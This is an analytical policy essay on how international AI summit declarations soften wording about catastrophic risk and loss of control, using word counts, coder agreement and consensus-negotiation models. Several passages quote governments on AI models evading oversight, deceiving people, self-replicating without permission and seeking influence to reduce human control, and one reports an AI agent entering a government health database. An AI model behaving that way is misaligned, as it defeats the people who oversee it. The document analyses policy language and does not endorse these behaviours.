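The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" has become common in these texts. The G7 gave it as the aim of the Hiroshima code in October 2023, and the General Assembly put it in the title of its March 2024 resolution. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the Assembly's explanation that such systems are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible.

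A reader worried about loss of control can take "safe" and "reliable" to cover it, because a system that escapes its makers is neither. But the list doesn't include "controllable" or mention being able to shut a system down. A government that endorses the phrase has agreed to promote AI with certain good qualities, and can still deny having accepted that anything in particular might go wrong.

"Human oversight" only sometimes shifts the topic away from loss of control. Among the thirteen texts, the phrase seems to appear first in the one from Bletchley, where governments listed "appropriate human oversight" alongside fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, one paragraph before they turned to frontier AI. In that list, it most naturally means a person checking a machine's decisions, such as a bank employee reviewing a refused loan. The governments agreed only that the matter "needs to be addressed".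 OECD ministers later asked AI actors for safeguards such as "capacity for human agency and oversight", partly to deal with misuse, so the danger in that text comes largely from the user.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) uses "meaningful human oversight" in both an everyday and a more demanding sense. The phrase first appears in a list of general principles, next to data protection. Three paragraphs later, it is a safeguard against the "misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic models, meaning models that can carry out long tasks on their own. There, oversight has to include noticing and stopping a system that is working against its makers' wishes. Worried readers can point to this later passage, though a sceptical government can still read the phrase in its everyday sense, such as having a person review a refused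 loan.

### Phrases that describe the danger in technical terms

The Hiroshima code asks developers to test for the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". Developers can normally stop a misbehaving model by switching it off, but if it has copied itself onto computers they don't run, the copies will keep working, and the developers may not know how many there are. A model that trains other models could also pass its faults on to them.

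A sceptical government could reasonably reply that copying is ordinary for software and that companies often use one model to help train another. It could also point out that the G7 drafters did not specify that the copying happens without permission, and that they put "self-replicating" in quotation marks, as if to keep some distance from the word.

The verbs are even weaker. Organisations that endorse the code "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", and to work with others to assess and reduce them. The governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring tools.

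The G7 code lists AI self-copying between an item on health and safety and one on bias and discrimination, and the drafters did not state what it could lead to. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* therefore seems to go too far in calling the code a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity the way nuclear war or the climate crisis does.

Seven months later, the ministers in Seoul supplied the missing condition. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and they listed ways in which it might do so:

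- getting around its safeguards
- manipulating and deceiving people
- replicating and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission"

"Capability or propensity" covers two different worries. A model has the capability to evade oversight if it can do so when someone sets it that task, and the propensity if it tends to do so without being asked. "Capability" would have been enough for a government worried only about criminals using the model. By adding "propensity", the ministers accepted that the model itself might be the source of the risk.

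This wording leaves a sceptic much less to deny. The ministers wrote "could be posed" and "potential", so a government can still say that it accepted no estimate of likelihood. It can also argue that evading oversight doesn't amount to escaping control, just as a bank can keep running while its auditors miss a fraud. But it can't easily claim that the passage is about minor problems such as rude chatbots. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) put the passage into everyday English as AI's "ability to dodge human control".

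The ministers' label for all this, "severe risks", is vaguer than the examples under it. They did not define "severe", and their plan to identify thresholds at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" only repeats the word. The condition about mitigations also lets a company concede that its model is dangerous in principle but argue that its safeguards keep the actual risk below severe. A worried reader can still infer mass casualties from the ministers' other example, help with chemical or biological weapons, though a sceptical government can reply that the text contains no number of deaths.

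Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported in its headline that the countries were "to set red lines". Wasil and Durgin record that a group of scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere had used that term in 2023 for limits that would require "immediate termination" of a system and all its copies. The ministers in Seoul set out only an "ambition of developing proposals" for thresholds, and they did not say what a government should do once a model crossed one.

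### Why technical wording can carry more than "catastrophic"

At Bletchley, governments accepted only a potential for catastrophic harm. It is hard to think of an experiment that would contradict this claim, because a model that behaves well now could still cause harm later.

The Seoul wording suggests experiments that researchers could run. To measure capability, they could put a model in a closed test environment, tell it to copy its own files to another machine, and record whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they could then give it an unrelated task, leave the other machine accessible, and see whether it copies itself anyway.

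Strong words are also less clear than they look. In the Bletchley roundtable summaries, one group used "existential threat" for what future AI might pose if it were misaligned or badly controlled. The next group, meeting at the same summit on the same day, used the phrase quite differently, writing that known frontier AI poses "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". A description of a specific behavior, such as replication without human approval, is much harder to apply to such different risks.

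One objection to technical wording is that it leaves out how bad things could get. A program that copies itself without permission might be a nuisance, like many computer worms, or it might be impossible to ever switch off, and the Seoul ministers didn't say which they meant. A finance minister deciding how much money AI safety deserves would learn more from the word "catastrophic". Technical phrases also need interpreting, and Information Age's reading of the Hiroshima item suggests that an interpretation can go well beyond the wording.

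One kind of wording describes the scale of the harm and the other describes how it might happen, so a full warning would need both. At Bletchley, governments indicated the scale but were vague about how people might lose control. In Seoul, ministers spelled out how that might happen but described the scale only as "severe". A 2024 statement from the scientists' dialogue did both, warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and tracing them to "misuse and loss of control". Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, were speaking for themselves.

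## Can the softening be measured?

Researchers can measure softening roughly by counting words from a set list or by having people grade passages on a scale. Counting is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it misses passages that describe a danger without using the listed words. Grading catches those passages but depends on judgement. Both methods show that the wording of the summit texts softened between Bletchley and New Delhi. But four texts are too few to establish a trend, and some of the word counts suggest the opposite.

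### Choosing the texts and the words

Measuring softening starts with choosing a corpus, the set of texts to analyse, which should contain either drafts with their final versions or successive texts of the same kind. Drafts are better evidence because the host, the purpose and most of the participants stay the same, but they are hard to get. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that delegations in Brussels received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration on 10 February 2026, eight days before the summit opened. The draft's opening sentence, about sharing the benefits of AI, matches the final text word for word.

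The researcher should write down the rule for including texts before reading them. Otherwise the researcher can too easily pick texts that support a favored conclusion.

The next decision is which parts of a document to count. Titles, annexes and lists of signatories are usually left out. The New Delhi declaration has about 891 words of text and another 96 in its list of endorsers, so counting the list would lower every rate by about a tenth.

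The researcher next needs a list of words to search for. It should include words for the danger, such as "extinction", and comparison words that show what else the drafters wrote about. The researcher also has to decide whether to search for word stems, since "catastroph-" matches both "catastrophe" and "catastrophic". Ideally the list comes from outside the corpus, such as from an expert report, because a researcher who adds "replication" after reading the Seoul ministerial statement is certain to find it there.

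Because texts differ in length, the usual measure is a rate: the number of hits, divided by the number of words, times 1,000.

### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

The researcher splits each text into passages, usually sentences, and grades each passage's naming level from 0 to 4. Two people should do this separately. Hiding the dates helps, because a coder who expects a decline may unintentionally give later texts lower grades.

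The researcher then reports how well the coders agreed. Plain percentage agreement is misleading here, since most sentences in these texts name no danger at all. Two coders who marked nearly everything as harmless would agree most of the time, even if they had hardly read the passages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

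Suppose coders A and B read 100 passages and decide only whether each reaches level 2. Both say yes to 10 passages and both say no to 80. A alone says yes to 6, and B alone says yes to 4.

- Observed agreement is (10 + 80) ÷ 100 = 0.90.
- A said yes to 16% of passages and B to 14%, so by chance both would say yes 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.0224 of the time.
- By chance both would say no 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.7224 of the time, which brings chance agreement to 0.7448.
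- Kappa is (0.90 − 0.7448) ÷ (1 − 0.7448) = 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, many researchers treat 0.6 as a rough minimum and 0.8 as good, so 90% agreement is just about acceptable. With all five naming levels, a weighted kappa works better because it penalizes confusing level 0 with level 4 more than confusing level 3 with level 4.

The levels assigned to the thirteen texts come from one reading, so there is no measure of agreement between coders (kappa) yet. Two coders would probably disagree on borderline cases, such as the Hiroshima code's reference to a chain reaction.

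### A count of four summit texts

The table applies the word count to one text from each summit: *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the leaders' text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi declaration as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade. The count leaves out headings, annexes and lists of countries. Rates per 1,000 words are in brackets.

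| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,135 | 682 | 796 | 891 |
| "catastroph-" | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "extinction" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "control" | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 (10.6) | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "development" | 5 (4.4) | 7 (10.3) | 8 (10.1) | 11 (12.3) |
| "inclusive" | 6 (5.3) | 2 (2.9) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
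| Naming level | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The word "safety" appears 12 times in the 1,135 words of the Bletchley Declaration, or 10.6 times per 1,000 words. It appears 4 times in the 796 words of the Paris statement, or 5.0 times per 1,000.

The danger words are so rare that we can learn almost nothing from their rates. "Catastrophic" appears once in roughly 3,500 words of summit text, and if one delegation at Bletchley had persuaded the others to drop it, its row would be all zeros. "Safety" appears often enough to be more useful. Its count falls by four at each summit until it reaches zero, and the fall is steeper than it looks, because two of the four uses in Paris are in a sentence praising the past work of Bletchley and Seoul.

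### Where the counts go wrong

The Seoul leaders, however, mentioned safety at a slightly higher rate than the Bletchley governments did, although their text dropped from level 3 to level 1. This is partly because they named the AI Safety Summit, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and a statement on AI Safety Science, and each title counts as a hit. Without titles, Bletchley has the higher rate, with 11 uses (9.7 per 1,000 words) to Seoul's 5 (7.3).

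The count for "inclusive" has a similar problem. Seoul has the lowest rate of the three texts that contain the word. But it also contains "inclusivity" three times, and counting the stem "inclusiv-" gives it 5 hits and a rate of 7.3, the highest of the four texts.

The "development" row is the least reliable because the word has several meanings. Its rate nearly triples between Bletchley and New Delhi, but that isn't good evidence that economic development crowded out talk of danger. At Bletchley, four of the five uses concern economic or sustainable development. In New Delhi, only one of the eleven clearly does. Four others concern skills and the workforce, two are in the phrase "research and development", and four are about building AI systems or setting up projects. If only the economic sense counts, the rate falls from 3.5 to 1.1. If training workers counts too, it rises to 5.6. Whether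 development took up more of the text therefore depends on which meanings the researcher counts.

Word counts also miss descriptions of risk that don't use the listed terms. Neither the AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any of the first four terms in the table, but in the Seoul statement ministers described models deceiving people and replicating without permission. Grading separates the two texts, with Seoul at level 2 and New Delhi at level 0. Adding "oversight" to the word list would catch the Seoul passage, but it would also catch the everyday use of the word at Bletchley.

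A keyword search also counts denials. A program searching for "existential" would score the Bletchley roundtables' reassurance that the models of the time posed no existential risk the same as a warning.

Length distorts rates in another way. A 12,000-word report that mentioned catastrophe five times would have a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 words, less than half of Bletchley's, even though Bletchley mentions it only once. This is one reason to publish the raw counts and the highest naming level next to the rate.

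The sample is also small, with only four summits. The levels 3, 1, 1 and 0 can fall in twelve different orders, and only one of them never rises. If the summits had come in random order, this pattern would turn up one time in twelve, or about 8%. Using the Seoul ministers' text in place of the leaders' gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, a pattern that chance would produce one time in 24, or about 4%. Many researchers call a result significant below 5%, so whether the decline passes that test depends on which of two texts, agreed a day apart, represents Seoul. Even the 4% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people study the summit series partly because it seemed to decline.

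The decline is still real, but four texts can't support a claim about a general tendency, such as a yearly rate of softening or a forecast for the next summit.

### What other researchers have counted

Larger studies have measured other things. Turobov, Coyle and Harding analysed 714 policy documents from 2016 to March 2024 in *Moving beyond competition*, written for the Bennett School at Cambridge. Of these, 363 came from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help sort the material into themes, reviewed the results by hand, and mapped which themes the organisations shared.

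The paper found thirteen themes in the UN documents, including human rights, sustainable development, disarmament, education and healthcare. None was about catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI. The WTO documents had a theme called "AI risks and concerns", but it covers national security, ethics, markets and the cost of regulation.

This fits with the UN talking about AI mainly in terms of rights and development, but it is weak evidence about softening. Each theme is a large cluster of passages, so a single sentence like the one at Bletchley could be grouped under a theme about something else. Turobov and colleagues were looking for areas where countries could cooperate, and their themes reflect that. Half of the documents came from a search of OECD publications, many of which are probably staff reports that no government negotiated. The period also ends before Seoul, so it leaves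 out most of the decline.

The quoted UN passages also include some very blunt wording. One sentence describes weapons that can choose targets and kill without human involvement as "morally repugnant" and calls for international law to prohibit them, yet it contains none of the danger words in the table.

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of all kinds of existential risk. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30, which they described as scant, covered everything else, including pandemics, asteroids, AI and existential risk as a general category.

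Their result is a useful baseline for the years before ChatGPT, but the same search would probably find more today. The Secretary-General's 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* discussed existential risk explicitly (finm and ab, *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, 2021). *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), co-written by an official from the UN's disaster risk office, discussed the drivers of "global and existential catastrophes". But governments negotiated neither report. A rising count in the UN library could therefore mean that officials and experts had become bolder while member states had not. To find out, a researcher would have to sort the hits by kind of text.

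For the G7, one available measure is whether a text uses the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, pointed out that the leaders' 2025 statement on AI for prosperity doesn't. The absence is more informative because he compared the statement with earlier G7 texts. By his account, the group was enthusiastic about AI from 2016 to 2018, became more worried after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and then returned to enthusiasm. The leaders did mention safety in 2018, in a list of issues for industry to address. A study that starts in 2023 rather than 2016 would miss the rise in concern and show only the decline.

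*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes a similar turn "from safety to action" and treats the addition of innovation to the Seoul agenda as an early sign of it. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how powerful people use language, to study AI executives. It supports the idea that the wider conversation changed, but it doesn't show that governments changed the wording of their declarations as a result.

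### Speeches compared with negotiated texts

There are far more speeches than declarations. Every September, leaders address the UN General Assembly in its General Debate. In 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers (66%) raised AI, against five delegations four years earlier, according to figures from the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, in Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). More speakers raised AI than raised climate change or human rights.

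The report of the figures doesn't explain the counting method, and a passing reference may count the same as ten paragraphs. The choice of comparison year also makes the growth look larger, because the 2022 debate took place about two months before ChatGPT came out. Recent news probably raised the later count. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a week in which the Security Council held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI risk and Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. Still, counting errors can't plausibly explain a rise from five to 128.

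The figure measures attention to AI, so a president asking for cheaper computing power and one warning of human extinction each add one to the total.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, has been more explicit than the Assembly's resolutions. At a press briefing on 16 September he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Six days later he urged world leaders to tackle the same three threats, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

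The remark scores level 4 because he used the word "existential" about AI. A stricter coder might object that few people think inequality will wipe out humanity, so its place on the list suggests he meant something like "extremely grave". "Runaway AI" on its own describes a loss of control without an outcome, which would be level 2. Two careful coders could therefore score one of the most quoted phrases of the week two levels apart.

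Whichever level the remark gets, comparing it with the Assembly's resolutions would not measure softening, because they have different authors. A fairer comparison would use the same governments for both. Two coders could grade the AI passages in the 128 statements and compare each country's level with that of the resolutions it accepted. If most leaders stay at level 1 when they speak for themselves, the resolutions are roughly as mild as the governments' own statements. If many reach level 3 or 4, something in the negotiation is weakening the wording.

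Rahman's summary of the debate gives only a faint hint of which it would be. He reported that questions of control, accountability and equitable access were prominent. But he also warned of a divide in which a few countries and companies control the technology, so "control" in those speeches may often have meant who owns AI and only sometimes whether anyone can stop it.

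## How does drafting by consensus remove strong words?

Every government has to tolerate a phrase for it to stay in a consensus text, so one determined government can usually get it struck. This explains some of the mild wording on AI, though probably less than people assume. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU kept the word "catastrophic" but dropped a description of AI systems trying to gain influence.

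### From first draft to adoption

Diplomats call writing the first version "holding the pen". It is a strong position because other delegations have to use up time and goodwill to change the draft. The host holds the pen for a summit declaration, and the presidency holds it in the G7. At the OECD, the secretariat usually drafts for a committee of members. In the General Assembly, any member state can propose a draft, and the sponsor normally runs the talks on it.

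According to a UN General Assembly report, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, divided its 2025 session into a general debate, informal consultations on drafts, and action on them. The wording mostly changes during the consultations, which usually leave no public record.

When delegations disagree, the drafter puts the disputed words in square brackets. A sentence might then read "AI could cause [serious] [severe] [catastrophic] harm". All the brackets must be removed before the text is adopted. Keeping "catastrophic" requires the objectors to give way, so it is easier to keep the mildest adjective or delete all three.

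Delegates often settle disputes over wording with agreed language, meaning wording from an earlier adopted text, because they can accept it without consulting their governments. In the UN General Assembly, this practice works against strong words on AI. The Assembly's own AI resolutions contain the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but no phrase about catastrophe. The Bletchley Declaration does mention catastrophic harm, but more than 160 of the Assembly's 193 members never endorsed it.

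Agreed language can also protect a strong word. Quartz reported that at a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, Saudi Arabia asked to delete "adverse" from a reference to observed adverse impacts. Denmark and Chile objected that "adverse" was approved language, and the delegates kept it.

Near the end of negotiations, the chair may use a silence procedure, circulating a text that counts as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. Breaking silence means objecting openly and delaying everyone, so governments tend to save it for wording they strongly dislike. A delegate without instructions on an unfamiliar claim about AI may still find it safer to object, since a foreign ministry is more likely to complain about wording that was too strong than wording that was too weak.

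A few senior negotiators settle the last disputes by trading concessions across paragraphs. A government might drop its objection to a sentence on funding if another gives up an adjective. Risk words are probably easy to trade away, because nobody loses money when they are removed. At the AI summits, much of this bargaining happens before the leaders arrive. British officials wanted the Bletchley wording settled by 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, and EU governments had approved the Paris statement four days before that summit began.

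### What the rules require

The OECD's founding convention requires all members to agree to a Recommendation, but a member can abstain without blocking it. The Recommendation then doesn't apply to that member. A government with doubts about a phrase can therefore abstain instead of vetoing the whole Recommendation.

The G7 has no written voting rule. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts, and each leader has to accept the result. A leader can hardly abstain in such a small group, because a communiqué backed by only six of the seven would no longer be a G7 communiqué.

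The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so in principle no single state can remove a word from one. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, such as the budget, and a simple majority for the rest. Abstentions do not count in either calculation.

Governments often avoid voting even where the rules allow it. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reproduces figures from a database of international environmental agreements. The formal rules called for unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but governments used one or the other in 79%. The rules called for a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, in 22% of cases, but governments used one in 8%.

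### Underdal's law

In a 1980 book on fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal gave the standard account of how requiring unanimity limits ambition. His "law of the least ambitious programme" states that collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". According to Hovi and Sprinz, the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, that states choose according to the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own gains.

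Suppose five delegations are negotiating a sentence on AI risk. The strongest naming levels they can accept are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Each would also accept anything weaker, and all prefer a weak sentence to no text.

| Wording | Delegations that accept it | Strictest rule under which it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5 of 5 | Unanimity |
| Level 2 | 4 of 5 | Two-thirds majority |
| Level 3 | 3 of 5 | Simple majority |
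| Level 4 | 1 of 5 | None of these |

Unanimity produces level 1, although four of the five delegations would have accepted stronger wording. The most reluctant delegation alone determines the result. The sentence would move to level 2 if that delegation did, but it would stay at 1 even if the two delegations at level 3 became convinced that extinction is a real danger and moved to 4. A campaign to alarm governments that are already worried would therefore not change the wording.

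Underdal limited the law to cases where governments consider a measure "only on its own merits", which excludes trading concessions across subjects. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement can't do without, have a real veto. At the Paris summit, the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, but 58 other countries did. A summit host therefore has to decide which governments it is unwilling to lose, and the wording needs to satisfy only those.

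### Does a larger group lose more words?

A second model deals with group size. Suppose each participant independently has a 5% chance of vetoing a given phrase. The phrase survives if nobody vetoes it, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ for n participants. The 5% is invented, so the table also gives results for 1%.

| Group | Participants | Survival with a 5% veto chance | Survival with a 1% veto chance |
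|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 | 70% | 93% |
| Bletchley | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| OECD | 38 | 14% | 68% |
| General Assembly | 193 | 0.005% | 14% |

Suppose each government independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a phrase, and one objection is enough to remove it. Every 13 or 14 extra participants then halve the phrase's chance of survival, and it would get through the full UN membership about once in 20,000 attempts. On this model, strong wording at the UN is very unlikely even if governments rarely object.

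The weakest assumption is that governments object independently. In New York many of them negotiate in blocs, with one delegate speaking for the EU and another for a large group of developing countries. If the 193 members behaved like 20 independent negotiators, each with a 5% chance of objecting, a phrase would survive 36% of the time. But objections can also spread, because a small state that dislikes a word may keep quiet until a large one objects, and then join in.

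The model also fits the texts poorly. The 29 participants at Bletchley kept "catastrophic", but the word appears in none of the three G7 texts scored earlier. If someone had proposed it all four times, the chance of it surviving only at Bletchley would be less than 1% under the model. The two Seoul texts are also evidence against the model, since the larger group accepted the stronger wording.

The most likely explanation is that nobody proposed "catastrophic" in some of these negotiations. Vetoes can remove only what somebody has put into a draft, and the model starts with the phrase already there. Group size may still matter a lot once a phrase has been proposed.

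### The leaked Bletchley draft

A leaked draft of the Bletchley declaration shows what wording was under consideration before the final version came out on 1 November 2023. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted at length from the draft, which was dated 16 October and had gone to the governments attending.

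| Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "issues of control, where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

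The sentence about catastrophe barely changed. The drafters replaced "significant" with "serious", which is if anything slightly stronger, since "significant" can mean merely noticeable. But "dangerous" appears four times in the leaked passages, always describing what AI models can do, and the drafters replaced it each time with a milder expression in the final text.

The change to the sentence on control matters more. In the draft, AI systems might try to increase their own influence "and reduce human control". A government that signed this would have accepted that an AI system could work against the people running it. The final sentence doesn't mention such a system, and the word "unintended" suggests an engineering fault. The drafters also changed "the most significant of these risks arise" to "substantial risks may arise", which no longer ranks misuse and loss of control above other dangers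 and allows that they might not occur at all. They strengthened the text in one place by adding that the models' capabilities are "hard to predict" as well as poorly understood.

The naming scale doesn't capture these changes, because both versions contain the strongest sentence and are therefore level 3. The drafters removed a level 2 description of how the harm might come about. Anyone who checked only for the word "catastrophic" would conclude that the British had won the argument over wording.

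The British government had used "loss of control" in its introduction to the summit, but the draft of 16 October already had "issues of control". If the second phrase replaced the first, the change came before this round of negotiation, and the hosts may have made it themselves to avoid a dispute.

The leak doesn't show who wanted the later changes. It probably wasn't the European Commission, which was pressing for attention to loss of control in advanced systems. Another government may have objected to the suggestion that machines scheme. British officials may equally have dropped it after a scientist complained that "seek" attributes motives to software. In that case, the change would be ordinary editing and little evidence that drafting by consensus removes strong words.

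The word "catastrophic" surely survived partly because the prime minister of the host country wanted it. It may also have survived because governments with different fears could accept it. A government worried about terrorists with a biological weapon and one worried about runaway AI can both sign a text that mentions "catastrophic harm", but only the second would have been comfortable with a mention of systems that seek influence.

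### Hosts, trades and earlier wording

The order in which delegations consider proposals can matter as much as what they want. Hovi and Sprinz show this with two parties that decide by unanimity and both prefer any agreement to none. In a version of their example adapted to AI, government A wants "catastrophic" and government B wants "severe". If the chair proposes "catastrophic" first, B can reject it, knowing that A will then settle for "severe". If the chair proposes "severe" first, A can reject it, knowing that B will then settle for "catastrophic".

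The example works only if a rejected phrase can't return, and real talks are rarely so strict. But a host has a similar power when it circulates a nearly finished text with nine days left. Governments then have to choose between that declaration and none, and few will let a summit fail over one adjective. A host can also leave catastrophe out of the first draft, so that a government worried about it has to persuade all the others to add it.

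Reluctant governments can also change their position in return for concessions. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member and had a veto. The others compensated its allies until it stood alone, and it gave way. An AI negotiator could offer a doubtful government a paragraph on access to computing in return for accepting one on catastrophic risk. The Bletchley draft gave prominent space to the opportunities of AI in health and education, but there is no direct evidence that anyone traded this for language on catastrophe.

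Hovi and Sprinz point out that in many organisations the existing rule stays in force if talks fail, whereas Underdal assumed that each state would go its own way. Keeping the existing rule gives its supporters a veto. France, for example, could protect European farm subsidies for as long as ending them required its consent.

This may help to explain why OECD wording has held up better than summit wording. The OECD amends one standing Recommendation, so a member that likes the 2024 clause on overriding and retiring AI systems can refuse to delete it. Each summit produces a new declaration, so governments in New Delhi could leave out the Bletchley sentence about catastrophic harm without having to repeal it, and a government that wanted it back needed everyone's agreement. The sentence was still agreed language from an earlier summit, but that could help only if a delegate asked to include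 it.

### The vote of November 2026

If the need for consensus keeps strong words out, they should return when governments vote. The Second Committee provided a test on 25 November 2026, when it approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports these figures, relying on the UN's press release. Russian outlets, including the legal news agency РАПСИ in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), give 42 abstentions, which does not affect the outcome.

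The draft has 13 paragraphs and covers only non-military AI, according to Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, China, Egypt and India were among the countries that voted for it. By these accounts, it affirms the UN's role in discussing AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also calls for technology transfer, linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and narrower digital divides. The only prominent danger is the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. None of the accounts mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control, and the provisions they describe would put the draft at level 1.

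Voting freed the wording from the need for consensus, so Russia, the sponsor, could keep an emphasis that 57 governments voted against. But Russia had shown no wish to name catastrophe, and the majority's priorities on this occasion were about development.

Russia still had to bargain, and its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, described removing the most problematic provisions after other delegations complained. He said they had objected to parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue, and too much attention to open-source technology. A sponsor that needs only a simple majority usually wants a much bigger one, because a narrow win carries little political weight. Russia's draft received 79 votes in favor, from 41% of the UN's members. Those were 58% of the votes for and against, so the draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

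The opponents' stated reasons had little to do with risk either. EconoTimes reports that Ireland, speaking for the EU, accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

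The vote was fairly ordinary for the committee, which voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved that day. It had voted on nine of 12 the day before, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). Some votes are lopsided. In November 2025 the committee adopted a text on information technology by 174 votes to two, with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, and Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that only Paraguay joined it in voting no. A country that can't be persuaded to accept a text can force a vote, but one or two votes against the text won't stop the other countries from adopting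 it.

This weakens the excuse that UN texts negotiated in New York need unanimity. It also means that sponsors who still dilute a text to avoid a vote may face one anyway.

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, provides better evidence that voting can allow stronger wording. It voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted in 2025, according to the United Nations. They included two resolutions on military AI, one of them on the dangers of bringing AI into the control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the other. Under strict consensus, any of the five could have stopped it. Unlike with the Russian draft, the sponsors here both wanted to write about a grave danger and had the votes.

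### Line by line at the climate panel

Few drafts of AI texts have leaked, but researchers and journalists have followed the IPCC's approval meetings for decades. Scientists write the panel's long reports, and government delegates approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) put the number of governments involved at 195 in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. If the simple veto model were right, almost nothing controversial would be approved.

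Some strong statements fail to win consensus. While governments were approving the IPCC's most recent synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line stayed out, according to a journalist's account in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* summary.

Drafters replace other strong words with weaker ones. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells the climate scientist Michael Mann's story of the 1995 report, when scientists and delegates from major oil exporters argued for two days over whether human influence on the climate was "appreciable". They settled on "discernible", which is weaker because an influence can be large enough to detect without being large enough to matter. The governments still accepted the more important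 point, that people were changing the climate.

The carbon budget survived mostly intact. It is the finding that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so any temperature limit leaves a fixed amount still to emit. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions in 2013, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. *Changing climate change* attributes its survival partly to the scientists' preparation. They had heard that some governments disliked the idea and had made sure they could back up each sentence in the underlying chapter.

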